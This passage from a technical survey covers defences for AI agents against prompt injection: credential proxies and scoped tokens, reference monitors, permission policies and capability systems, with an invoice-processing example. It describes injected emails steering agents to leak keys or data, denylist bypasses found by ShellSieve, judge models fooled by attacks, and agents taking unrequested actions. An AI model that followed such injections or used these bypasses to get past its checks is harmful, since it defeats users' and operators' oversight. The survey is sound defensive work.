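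In the invoice case, the attacker would try to send the mail key out through any channel the filter permits. If that worked, the attacker could read the whole mailbox and email customers in the bookkeeper's name from any machine, even after the agent had stopped, until someone revoked the key.

A second arrangement keeps the key outside the sandbox, in a proxy that adds it to approved requests. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real credential in requests to approved hosts. An attacker who hijacks the invoice agent can then steal only the placeholder, which is useless anywhere else. But the attacker can still use the agent to send any request the proxy will approve. If the key permits sending email, the attacker can send email through the agent until the session ends.

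This protection depends on several settings:

- The proxy has to decrypt traffic to insert the key. If decryption is off, the placeholder goes out unchanged and the login fails, but nothing leaks.
- The user can list the hosts that may receive a credential. Without that list, the proxy will insert it in requests to every allowed host, so the mail key could reach the spreadsheet service.
- A user can hide only the secret part of a file by describing its pattern. If the pattern matches nothing, commands can read the real file by default, although a stricter setting blocks it.

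Claude Code ignores any settings for this substitution in a project's own files. Otherwise, a malicious project could make the proxy send the user's credentials to a host specified in those files.

An operator can avoid decryption by moving the operation outside the sandbox. The agent calls a tool such as "read invoice", and a service elsewhere logs in to the mailbox and returns the text. Anthropic's hosted service now does something similar. A proxy identifies the agent's session, fetches the matching credential from a vault and makes the call. Anthropic says neither the sandbox nor the runtime that calls the model receives the credential.

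The third arrangement is a short-lived token limited to one task. A credential broker, a service outside the sandbox, keeps the long-lasting key and issues the token when the task starts. For the invoice task, the token might permit reading one mail folder and writing one spreadsheet for ten minutes, if those services offer such narrow permissions. Such a token resembles a capability, which a later section covers. An attacker who steals the token can use it from another machine until it expires, but can't send email with it.

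Compared with a key that lasts 90 days, a ten-minute token is valid for a much shorter time:

(90 × 24 × 60) / 10 = 12,960

Software can copy a folder or overwrite a spreadsheet in seconds, so making the token's lifetime 12,960 times shorter doesn't reduce the harm from an attack proportionally. If the attacker is ready to act immediately, the token's permissions matter more than its expiry time. Expiry helps most if someone finds the token later, for example in a log.

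Anthropic judged narrow permissions too weak by themselves because they rely on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token. NVIDIA likewise considers keeping the raw credential out of the agent's reach a stronger boundary. It makes sense to combine the two methods by having a proxy hold a limited, short-lived token, so that an attacker has no token to steal and few permitted requests to misuse.

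| Arrangement | What the attacker can steal | What the attacker can do during the task | What the attacker can do afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in the environment | The key | Anything the key permits, from any machine | The same, until someone revokes the key |
| Proxy adds a long-lasting key | A useless placeholder | Anything the proxy approves, through the agent | Nothing new once the session ends |
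| Short-lived token in the sandbox | The token | The task's operations, from any machine | The same, until the token expires |
| Proxy adds a short-lived token | A useless placeholder | The task's operations, through the agent | Nothing new once the session ends |

None of these arrangements recovers data that the attacker has already copied.

When the proxy holds the key, one component both filters traffic and supplies credentials. Vercel's firewall does this, adding credentials at the network boundary so that they never enter the sandbox, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. This would have limited the loss from the flaw that AIR found, because code in the sandbox can't leak a key it doesn't have. A flaw that gave an attacker control of the firewall would be worse, because it could expose both the keys and the route out of the sandbox.

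### Telling the agent from the user

If an invoice agent logs in as the bookkeeper, the spreadsheet service can't distinguish its actions from hers. The service can't give the agent narrower permissions than hers, and its log will show that she made every change. Delegated identity solves this by naming both the agent and the bookkeeper in the credential.

Most of the work on this builds on OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets an application act for a user without learning the user's password. The user approves the application, and a login server gives it an access token. In May 2025, Senarath (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed adding the agent to this process, so that the token records the path of delegation from user to agent. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, the later version of the draft held by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), works roughly as follows for the invoice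 agent:

1. The application sends the bookkeeper to the login server and identifies the agent that wants access.
2. She logs in and approves that particular agent, and the server returns a temporary code.
3. The application sends back the code with a second token, which proves the agent's identity.
4. The server checks that this is the agent she approved. It then issues an access token that, as the login company WorkOS explains, names the user, the application and the agent.

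The spreadsheet service could then let the agent add a row but require the bookkeeper herself to delete one. An administrator could also revoke the agent's access without locking her out. However, the service can't tell from the token whether someone has hijacked the agent. A hijacked agent still has its own identity and the bookkeeper's approval, so the service has to rely on its limits on agents for protection.

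*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) is a draft that expired in February 2026, according to its history. OAuth already has a field that can name the party acting for someone else, but McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications don't define its use consistently across token types. McGuinness also points out that the token's "subject" field is ambiguous, because it may refer to the user, to a program acting on its own or to an agent acting for someone. Two services can therefore both follow the standards and still identify different parties as the one acting.

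Several other drafts appeared in 2026, with different emphases:

- Cruz (2026), in *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0*, would add the agent's identity, its task and any requirement for human oversight to the token.
- Kasselman (2026) treats authority that a user delegates separately from authority that an agent obtains for itself.
- Xue (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combines evidence of the user's consent with delegation through several agents.
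- Kumar (2026), in *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization*, relies on existing mechanisms. It ties each token to one service and one sender, and narrows the permissions when an agent passes them on.

Tying a token to its sender would change the third row of the table above. The sender would have to prove that it holds a secret key, so an attacker who copied only the token couldn't use it from another machine. But if the key were also in the sandbox, the attacker might steal both.

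These are proposals, and services that want to recognize agents today have no single agreed format to follow. The US standards agency NIST is working on the same problem through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in February 2026. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST plans a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* offers a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis.

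There is also little academic research on these controls. Of the 39 papers that Rashidi reviewed, two concern identity and delegation and only one egress control. One of the identity papers shows that one unverifiable agent in a chain of delegation undermines verification of every agent after it. The egress paper tests a firewall that adjusts the level of detail in outgoing messages to what the task requires. For the invoice agent, such a firewall might let the supplier learn that the bookkeeper had recorded the invoice but not what else was in the spreadsheet.

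### What the restrictions cost

A strict allowlist also blocks access that agents legitimately need. A coding agent may need to read online documentation for an unfamiliar library or download a package nobody anticipated. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that conservative restrictions can prevent agents from finishing such tasks. Labels that follow sensitive data (see the section on untrusted text) might eventually allow more selective blocking.

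Some programs, such as database drivers that ignore Claude Code's proxy, fail even when their destination is on the allowlist. On macOS, several common command-line tools may also reject the certificates they receive inside the sandbox. For both problems, Anthropic's documentation suggests running the affected commands outside the sandbox, where they have the user's full access and no network limits. This gets the tools working, but each exception gives a hijacked agent another possible way around the filter.

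The list also needs maintenance, because services change their host names and new projects need new packages. If an organization locks the list, an administrator must make every addition. Broad entries reduce this work, but they also include the shared sites described above. Operators who decrypt traffic must also maintain certificates.

The expense and delay can be much greater for companies that test powerful models. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. When it published its account in August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI says the security work caused significant expense and delays to its research.

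## Permission rules and the component that enforces them

A list of allowed hosts can't let an agent read email but stop it from sending any, so the runtime has to check each tool call. The reference monitor does this by comparing the call and its arguments with a policy before the tool runs.

### How the monitor handles a tool call

Suppose the agent has tools for reading mail, sending mail and writing to a spreadsheet. A policy for the invoice task might be:

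```
allow   read_mail    when folder = "Invoices"
allow   write_cell   when file = "expenses" and column = "Amount"
                     and value is a number and value ≤ 5000
ask     write_cell   when file = "expenses" and column = "Amount"
                     and value is a number and value > 5000
refuse  everything else
```

When the model's output requests a tool, the monitor does the following:

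1. It receives the tool's name and arguments from the runtime.
2. It finds the rules for that tool and tests their conditions against the arguments.
3. It permits the call, refuses it, or asks the bookkeeper and waits for her answer.
4. It records the call, the decision and the rule behind it.

The table follows two calls through this policy. The agent makes the call on the right because the supplier's email contains an injection.

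| | Entering the amount | Emailing a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | write_cell | send_mail |
| Arguments | File "expenses", column "Amount", value 1240 | An unknown address, the contents of the mailbox |
| Matching rule | Amounts up to 5,000 | None |
| Decision | Permit | Refuse |
| Result | The tool writes the amount | The tool never runs, and the model receives the reason |

The monitor blocks the email without having to recognize the injection. But it would allow an entry of 2,140 if the model misread the invoice, because no rule contains the correct amount.

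Published systems work in much the same way. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a monitor that applies prohibitions before permissions and blocks any call that no rule covers. Depending on the rule, the monitor can respond to a blocked call by ending the session, referring the call to the user or returning an explanation to the model. It normally returns an explanation so that the agent can continue with the legitimate task.

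*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) specifies the Open Agent Passport, a signed credential that lists an agent's permitted operations and limits. The monitor refuses a call if the credential is inactive, if it doesn't list the operation, or if no policy covers that operation. Some policies also require a minimum level of identity verification. The monitor tests conditions such as the amount and the recipient only after these checks. It signs every log entry, which makes later tampering detectable. The hosted version takes a median of 53 milliseconds per decision, not counting the network trip. The specification also lets the monitor refer a decision to a person, but the reference software didn't yet implement this when the paper appeared in March 2026.

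These checks cannot stop an action that doesn't pass through the monitor. Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers, which requires no change to the agent but doesn't cover the agent's built-in tools. The Open Agent Passport relies on the runtime to call the monitor every time, so an attacker who controls the runtime can skip it. A monitor that permits a script to run doesn't check what the script does next, so the script still needs a sandbox.

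### Why the monitor shouldn't be a language model

Written instructions to the agent are a poor substitute for a monitor. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) gave an agent access to secret files and an email tool, and told it in the prompt not to leak data. The agent then read a document with an injection that disguised the leak as official business, and it sent out the secret in all five trials. When a monitor outside the model enforced the rule, no secret got out, and the agent still completed its ordinary task every time. Five trials are too few to estimate how often a written prohibition fails, but they show that it can fail repeatedly.

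Another option is to have a second model judge each call. The judge can use context that a rule ignores, so it might flag a payment because the supplier's bank details changed the day before. But an attacker may be able to mislead the judge as well as the agent, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites attacks that get past both a model and its guard. The judge also has no exact specification of what to allow, so nobody can prove that it will enforce the intended policy.

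Making the judge model's output deterministic doesn't solve this, because an attacker may still get a different answer by rewording the input. A rule about recipients depends only on the recipient in the call, so rewording the supplier's email can't change the result.

Explicit rules are also easier to tighten safely. If an operator removes a permission and changes nothing else, the monitor will still refuse every call it refused before. An operator who edits a judge's prompt can't be sure of this. A model is therefore most useful as an extra check that can refuse additional calls but can't override the rules' refusals.

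### What four enforcement systems achieved

Progent and the Open Agent Passport check individual calls, while *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) sets limits for a whole MCP server. FORGE, built by Palumbo and colleagues, can also consider what happened before a call.

| System | What a rule limits | Who writes the rules | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBound | The files, hosts and secrets a server can reach | A model drafts them, and people refine them | 5 of 14 malicious servers, and part of a sixth |
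| Open Agent Passport | The type, amount and recipient of a call | The operator | 74.6% under a permissive policy, 0% under a strict one |
| Progent | A call and its arguments | Mostly a model, for each task | 1.0%, down from 39.9%, and 3.9%, down from 70.3% |
| FORGE | A call and the events that may have influenced it | The operator, sometimes with a model's help | 0.9%, down from 14.1% |

The percentages come from different tests, so they don't rank the systems.

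AgentBound is modeled on Android's app permissions. Each server has a manifest listing general needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user then approves particular folders and hosts, and a container enforces the limits. In tests, these limits stopped a server from stealing a login key and others from contacting unapproved addresses. They couldn't stop a server whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect payments made through a different server, because those payments used a permitted route. The container added a few hundred milliseconds to start-up and less than one millisecond to each later operation, on average.

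The Open Agent Passport's result comes from a public contest in which people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorized transfers. Under the permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded. Under the strict policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed.

The 0% figure is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Uchibeke describes the strict policy in one place as having "zero capabilities" and a $0 limit, and in another as permitting transfers to listed recipients within set limits. If the agent had no permission to transfer anything, every attack and every legitimate payment was bound to fail. In that case, the contest shows that the monitor withstood the attacks, but not that an agent allowed to make payments would be equally safe. Contestants also chose which policy to attack, and Uchibeke founded the company that sells the system. In the permissive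 round, the model itself stopped about a quarter of the attacks (202 of 788) by declining to attempt a transfer.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, office and chat tasks with hostile instructions in some tool results, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which covers ten kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules stopped those attacks too.

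FORGE keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with a link wherever one may have influenced another. Its rules are in Datalog, a query language whose programs always finish and give a definite answer. One rule reads, in ordinary notation:

Deny(a) if ExternalSend(a) ∧ Tainted(a) ∧ HasSecret(a)

FORGE blocks an action that sends something outside the organization if both untrusted input and sensitive data may have influenced it. The invoice agent could email a supplier after reading only public material, but not after reading both a stranger's email and the payroll file. A rule that checks each call in isolation can't make this distinction.

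Palumbo and colleagues ran FORGE on AgentDojo five times, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks in each round. FORGE reduced attack success from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%. With a cruder defense, in which a model chose the permitted tools in advance, 3.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 73.4% of ordinary tasks. All of these agents also had a simple defense that repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. Without any defense, 25.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 39.9% in Progent's test. Both teams used the same model, so their test setups must have differed in other ways.

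A monitor can also help an agent complete more tasks. On a customer-service benchmark with detailed airline rules, FORGE raised the success rate from 74.7% to 81.5%. When it blocked a call that broke a rule, it returned an explanation, and the agent often corrected its mistake. The airline rules described the task closely, whereas the AgentDojo policy had to cover many different requests, which may help explain why that policy interfered with useful work more often.

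### Lists of forbidden commands

Coding agents commonly sort shell commands into three lists: commands to permit, commands to forbid, and all others, which go to the user or a model for a decision. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) tested the lists of forbidden commands, or denylists, with an automated tool, ShellSieve. They collected 1,709 denylists from public projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode.

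ShellSieve uses the commands on a blocklist to infer what the list's author wanted to prevent. If the list blocks a common command for displaying a file of secrets, ShellSieve assumes the author wants to keep the agent from reading that file. A language model then suggests other commands that might read it, and ShellSieve runs each one in a sandbox to check. Every bypass in the results therefore works, but the model may have missed others, so the real number of gaps could be higher.

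Chen and Lin tested seven file operations that a list's author might want to block, including reading, writing, deleting and copying. Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists had at least one gap. Popular projects sometimes did better, but at least 44.4% of their lists still had gaps. Chen and Lin also found an omission in the built-in list that sends risky commands to Claude Code's model-based judge, and reported it to Anthropic.

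List authors were more likely to overlook uncommon commands. Multi-purpose commands also got past more lists than single-purpose ones, perhaps because authors deliberately left them out to preserve their harmless uses. The short public help pages for the overlooked commands often mention the relevant operation, so most of these commands weren't obscure tricks.

A denylist that tries to block file reading needs 217 more entries on average, and installing new software can add further gaps. OpenClaw's command filter had the same weakness because it relied on a command's text to predict what it would do. A more dependable design keeps the secret file out of the sandbox, so that no program there can read it. A denylist can still catch mistakes, such as an agent about to delete a folder with the usual command.

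### Turning a request into rules

Even a perfect monitor can enforce only the policy it has. The bookkeeper asked her agent to enter the amount from this morning's invoice. The policy at the start of this section also needed a mail folder, a column name and a $5,000 limit, none of which she mentioned. Someone has to supply these details, and a wrong choice either blocks the task or allows more than the task requires.

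Instructions about meaning are harder still. If she adds "don't share anything confidential", the monitor needs to know which information counts, but no tool has an argument called "confidential". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a standard for a correct translation. The plain-language instructions N and the formal policy P should lead to the same decision on every action a in every state s that the system can reach:

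N(a, s) = P(a, s)

Nobody can check this directly, because N is ambiguous. The paper divides the problem into defining the terms that N uses, making the comparison reliable enough to be useful, and setting a limit on how far P can differ from N. All three remain unsolved, according to the paper.

Narrow rules don't remove the problem. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested permissions for individual calls and found that strict ones can block legitimate variations in a tool's arguments. They also can't detect sensitive content in an ordinary argument to an approved destination. For example, an agent allowed to reply to the supplier could paste the payroll into its reply.

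The agent's needs can also change during a task. Suppose the invoice turns out to be in euros, so the agent has to look up an exchange rate. In Progent, a language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Every proposal then goes to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old policy permits, and A(P′) the set that the new one permits, the change takes effect automatically only if

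A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Restricting the agent to a single row of the spreadsheet passes this test, but adding the exchange-rate tool fails it and so requires approval. The model can propose anything, but the set of permitted calls can't grow unless the user approves the addition or has chosen a setting that allows it.

The solver checks only whether a new policy permits anything the old one refused, so it can accept a policy that is wrong. If the old policy allowed replies to any address, hostile text could lead the model to restrict recipients to the attacker alone. The solver would accept this change because the old policy already allowed replies to the attacker, but the new policy would block the legitimate reply.

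*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes related criticisms of Progent, arguing that handwritten policies are prone to error and that hostile tool results might loosen the rules during an update. The solver would flag the loosening, so the second risk depends on how approvals work. In Progent's main tests, Shi and colleagues had the software approve every expansion automatically to represent a careless user, and attack success on AgentDojo was still only 1.0%. The initial policy reduced attack success to 2.5% without any updates, so it provided most of the protection. The model writes that policy before it sees any outside text, so an injection can't influence the policy.

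FORGE takes a more cautious approach by fixing the policy before the agent starts. A model can translate written instructions into Datalog, but people have to validate the result. One check looks for requirements that no rule covers, and another for rules that no requirement supports. FORGE can also search for contradictions and redundant rules. None of this guarantees a correct translation, and a fixed policy can't adapt to an unexpected request.

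AgentBound offers some evidence of how accurate model-written permissions are. Bühler and colleagues generated manifests for 296 popular MCP servers and asked the developers of 96 of them for a review. The replies they report correspond to 17 acceptances, 4 rejections and 4 discussions still open, while 71 developers didn't answer. The paper's accuracy figure of 80.9% appears to come from

17 / (17 + 4) ≈ 81%

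and so from only 21 decisions. In a second comparison, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The model agreed with them on about 96% of individual permissions but produced an identical manifest for only 28 servers. Most of the differences were permissions that the model had left out. Such omissions are more likely to break a server than to expose the user, but they do create pressure to grant more.

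Rashidi points out that every enforcement mechanism in the 39 papers reviewed depends on the policy author being honest and doesn't address mistakes in the policy. The checks in FORGE and Progent catch some mistakes, but they can't show that the bookkeeper would agree with the rules if she understood them.

### Asking the user

When the rules don't settle whether to allow an action, the monitor can ask a person. Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate for Claude Code. Chen and Lin conclude from this that a list of commands to ask about largely becomes a list of commands to permit, so the denylist provides most of the protection.

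The decline in attention that Anthropic also observed is better evidence of fatigue than the 93% approval rate, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 93% of requests if the other 7% deserved a refusal. Fatigue is especially dangerous because attacks are rare, and a user who has approved hundreds of harmless requests has little reason to study the next one.

The most direct remedy is to ask for approval less often. Sandboxing and staged file changes, described in earlier sections, both reduce the number of requests. In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, 6% of the proposed policy changes needed approval, because the rest added no permissions.

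The wording of an approval request matters too. A bookkeeper may not understand a shell command, but she can probably decide whether the agent should be able to look up exchange rates. Progent's approval requests concern permissions like this one, not single commands. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. That reviewer's job was to find and remove inappropriate rules, so the result shows what careful review can achieve but doesn't show how well a tired user would do.

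Progent also tested automatic settings that need no reviewer. Refusing every expansion was the safest, but it can stop an agent from finishing a task whose needs become clear only along the way. Approving every expansion let the agent complete more tasks, but slightly more attacks succeeded. An operator could reasonably refuse expansions for payments and outgoing email, and approve them for tools that only read harmless data.

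Academic work rarely covers the kinds of oversight that companies use, such as approval while the agent is running, according to one paper in Rashidi's review that examined dozens of studies and products.

### Permitted actions that nobody requested

An agent can also do something harmless that its permissions allow but the user never requested. Rashidi reports that the 500-scenario benchmark mentioned earlier measured this in about 7,500 runs with four agent products and six models. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI took unrequested actions much more often than OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing.

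Claude Code's rate rose to 17.1% only when the prompt lacked a statement of what the agent was authorized to do, so Rashidi suggests that the agent was relying on this statement instead of working out the limits from the task. Users should therefore include one, but a system shouldn't depend on it, since the model may ignore it after reading something else.

Rules for a specific task can prevent some of these actions. Suppose the invoice agent notices a mistake in last month's expenses and tries to correct it. The policy at the start of this section permits the change because it covers every cell in the "Amount" column. A rule that allowed the agent to fill in only one new row would block it. The bookkeeper might have welcomed the correction, but under that rule the agent would have to report the mistake and let her decide.

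## Capabilities: permissions carried by unforgeable references

A permission rule checks whether an agent may act on the file or address it has named, but usually not who supplied the name. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* shows what can go wrong, using an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so it had permission to write anywhere in that directory. The company kept its billing records there too. A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output to it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

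Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to tell the operating system which one it meant to use for a particular file. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. With ordinary Unix file permissions, for example, a program asks for a file by name, and whether the request succeeds depends on the account the program runs under.

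An agent running under the bookkeeper's account can make the same mistake. Suppose the supplier's email asks the agent to attach the payroll file to its reply. The supplier can't open that file, but the agent can, and the agent's request to open it doesn't record that the file's name came from the supplier.

### Why a list of permissions doesn't prevent the mistake

An access control list records who may use a resource and how. If the operating system checks the compiler's permission, it allows writes to both the statistics file and the billing file. If it checks the customer's permission instead, it stops the attack but also stops the compiler from writing its statistics, because customers have no right to that file. Requiring both permissions causes the same problem.

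Hardy also rejects checks on file names. The compiler couldn't refuse every file in its own directory, because someone with legitimate access might want output there. Refusing the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

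Hardy's solution was to combine the name and the permission in a single reference. The compiler would hold a reference to the statistics file, and the customer would give the compiler another for the debugging output. A customer without a reference to the billing file could not give the compiler one.

### What a capability is

Such a reference is a capability. In its simplest form it is a pair

c = (r, R)

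where r is a resource and R is a set of rights. A program can perform an operation on r only if it holds a capability whose R includes that operation. Knowing the resource's name isn't enough, and a program can't make a capability to someone else's resource for itself. (The word has other meanings. Linux uses it for certain administrator privileges, and CaMeL, an agent design covered in the next section, uses it for labels on data.)

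*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) adapts capabilities to tool calls. The issuer signs each capability, which specifies a tool, the permitted arguments, the type of operation and an expiry time. The runtime checks each call against these capabilities.

A holder can pass a capability on, and can narrow it first. The new capability is (r, R′), where

R′ ⊆ R

so nobody can pass on a right they don't have. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) applies this rule to skills, whose creator can grant them only a subset of its own capabilities.

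An expiry time or a limit on uses ends a capability automatically. To end one early, the giver can use a forwarder, a small program that relays requests to the real resource. The bookkeeper's runtime would give the agent a capability to the forwarder and keep the ability to switch the forwarder off. Switching it off also cuts off any helper the agent has passed the capability to. Miller and colleagues trace this method to 1974.

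### The invoice task, counted twice

Suppose the bookkeeper has 12,000 email messages and her account can open 3,000 files. An agent with her ambient authority can read or delete every message and read or change every file. That gives it

12,000 × 2 + 3,000 × 2 = 30,000

pairs of a resource and a right. It can also email any address and contact any host. Now suppose the runtime gives the agent only two capabilities:

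c₁ = (this morning's message, {read})

c₂ = (expenses spreadsheet, {write})

If the supplier's email hijacks the agent, the damage it can do differs greatly:

| What a hijacked agent can affect | With ambient authority | With two capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Messages it can read | 12,000 | 1 |
| Messages it can delete | 12,000 | 0 |
| Files it can read | 3,000 | 0 |
| Files it can change | 3,000 | 1 |
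| Hosts and email addresses it can contact | Any | None |

The agent can read only one message, which the supplier wrote, so sending it back to the supplier would reveal nothing. The spreadsheet is still at risk. If it has 600 rows and "write" covers both adding and changing rows, a hijacked agent could falsify all 600. Restricting the agent to adding rows protects the existing ones, and limiting that right to one use means it could add at most one false row.

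These figures are invented, and carefully written permission rules could come close to the same result. In practice, capabilities can assign permissions more finely than access lists usually do. Miller and colleagues point out that access lists usually name long-lasting accounts, because someone has to keep the lists up to date. A capability can go to a single running copy of a program, so two agents working for the bookkeeper at the same time can hold different permissions without separate accounts.

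The smaller numbers also assume that the agent doesn't have to find the message itself, as it did in the original example. Either the bookkeeper would have to select the message, or a separate search component would need access to the whole mailbox and return a capability to that one message.

### Capabilities in operating systems and WebAssembly

When a Unix program opens a file, the kernel gives it a number, called a file descriptor, to use for reading and writing. The number refers to an entry in a table that the kernel maintains, so a program can't gain access by making up a number. Descriptors therefore resemble capabilities, but they grant too much authority. For example, a program with a read-only descriptor can still request a change to the file's permissions.

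*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) addressed this in a prototype based on FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system. Capsicum wraps each descriptor in a capability that carries some of about 60 possible rights. A program can make a new capability from an old one only if the new rights are a subset of the old. The kernel checks these rights in the one function that turns descriptor numbers into files, which comes close to complete mediation.

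A process can also enter "capability mode", where it can no longer open files by their full paths or refer to other processes by number. Neither it nor any process it starts can leave this mode. For the invoice script, the runtime would open the PDF, restrict the descriptor to reading, and start the script in capability mode. The script could read the PDF but could not open the password file.

A capability can also cover a folder and everything below it. Watson and colleagues banned paths that go up to a parent folder, even if they end inside the permitted folder, because two cooperating sandboxes could otherwise escape by rearranging the folders during the check. This is another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

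Adapting a program to use capabilities can take little work. The researchers confined tcpdump, a network tool with a history of security flaws, in about ten lines of code, and the Chromium browser in about 100. One of Chromium's existing sandboxes had needed 22,000 lines. System calls that used capabilities ran only a few percent slower. But someone has to adapt each program, and many of the commands a coding agent runs open files by name.

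A WebAssembly module starts with no ordinary authority, and the functions it imports from the program that loads it serve as its capabilities. IronClaw, a security-focused alternative to OpenClaw, runs its tools as WebAssembly modules. The tools can write log messages and check the time freely. They need permission to read workspace files, make web requests, call other tools, or check whether a secret exists, and they never receive the secret itself.

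Tools start with none of these permissions, and IronClaw's documentation shows web access limited to one host and one group of paths. Pirch and colleagues still describe the system as coarse-grained. According to IronClaw's developer guide, each tool declares its permissions in its own file, so they are set per tool rather than per task. A mail tool would have the same permissions whether the bookkeeper wanted one message or a hundred.

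The file-reading function also takes a path as text. If the supplier's email can influence that path, the tool may become a confused deputy for any file it has permission to read. Passing the tool a reference to one open file would avoid this. Tools that run through an MCP server aren't in the WebAssembly sandbox.

### Signed tokens

Services on different machines have no shared kernel to keep a table of capabilities, so they use signed tokens instead. The usual OAuth tokens can give an agent more access than it needs. *CAPMAS* (2026), a paper on passing privileges between agents, gives the example of an agent that works on projects but inherits its user's access to personnel records. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, points out that only the login server can narrow an OAuth token. Exchanging the token for a narrower one takes a network request each time one agent delegates to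 another.

Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let the holder narrow a token without contacting anyone. The issuer signs the token's identifier with a secret, and each added restriction turns the previous signature into a new one:

s₀ = HMAC(secret, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "expenses spreadsheet only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "before 10:00 only")

HMAC is a keyed fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse. If the bookkeeper's agent passes on the restricted token with s₂, its helper can add a third restriction but can't remove the second, because that would require s₁. The spreadsheet service holds the secret, so it can recompute the chain and compare the result. Biscuit, an alternative format, uses public-key signatures, which let a service check a token without holding the issuer's secret. Its tokens also carry rules in a small logic language, according to *Vouchsafe* (2026).

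Tokens are harder to revoke than kernel capabilities because a service that checks tokens by itself can't detect that one has been withdrawn. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers several remedies, including a central service that confirms each token is still valid and tokens that agents must renew every five minutes or so. Both cause delays, and a withdrawn renewable token still works until it expires.

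Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, tie each token to one agent and session. In their example banking policy, a token permits one payment within 30 seconds. When an agent delegates a token, the action and resource stay the same, while the number of uses b, the expiry time e and the remaining number of delegations d must satisfy

b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Since d falls at each step, no chain of delegation can continue forever.

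### Capabilities that a compiler checks

Another approach is to have the agent write a short program instead of calling tools directly, and to check that program before it runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with the programming language Scala. The compiler tracks which capabilities each piece of code could use. For instance, a program might receive access to a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to keep that access after the block ends.

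The compiler can also require a piece of code to have no capabilities. Confidential files arrive in a wrapper, and only code without capabilities can process their contents. That code can summarize a secret document, but it can't send the summary anywhere, and the result comes back in a wrapper too.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 on a project containing secrets. They ran 120 combinations of an ordinary task and an injection, plus 11 tasks in which the user asked for the secrets directly or under a pretext. With the wrapper, neither model revealed a secret in any of the 131 trials. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11.

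The agents were about as useful when they wrote Scala. Three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better on customer-service tasks, while MiniMax's success rate at fixing software bugs fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. The guarantee doesn't cover outside commands the program starts, so Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox.

### PORTICO: withdrawing permissions when a subtask ends

An agent often needs a file for only one step but keeps access to it until the whole task is over. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, presents PORTICO, a reference monitor that withdraws such permissions. In the paper's main example, a coding agent adds a timeout setting to one source file and carries it over to a second:

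1. The agent starts with access to the first file and its test.
2. It requests the second file. A contract written in advance allows this, so PORTICO issues handles for reading and writing it.
3. The agent edits the second file, and the test passes.
4. PORTICO cancels the handles and stops offering them to the model.

A model can output any text, including an old handle, so PORTICO checks each handle against its own record of valid handles. The model also can't extend or reopen a permission by making claims about its progress, because PORTICO relies on trusted events, such as the result of a test it ran itself or a person's approval.

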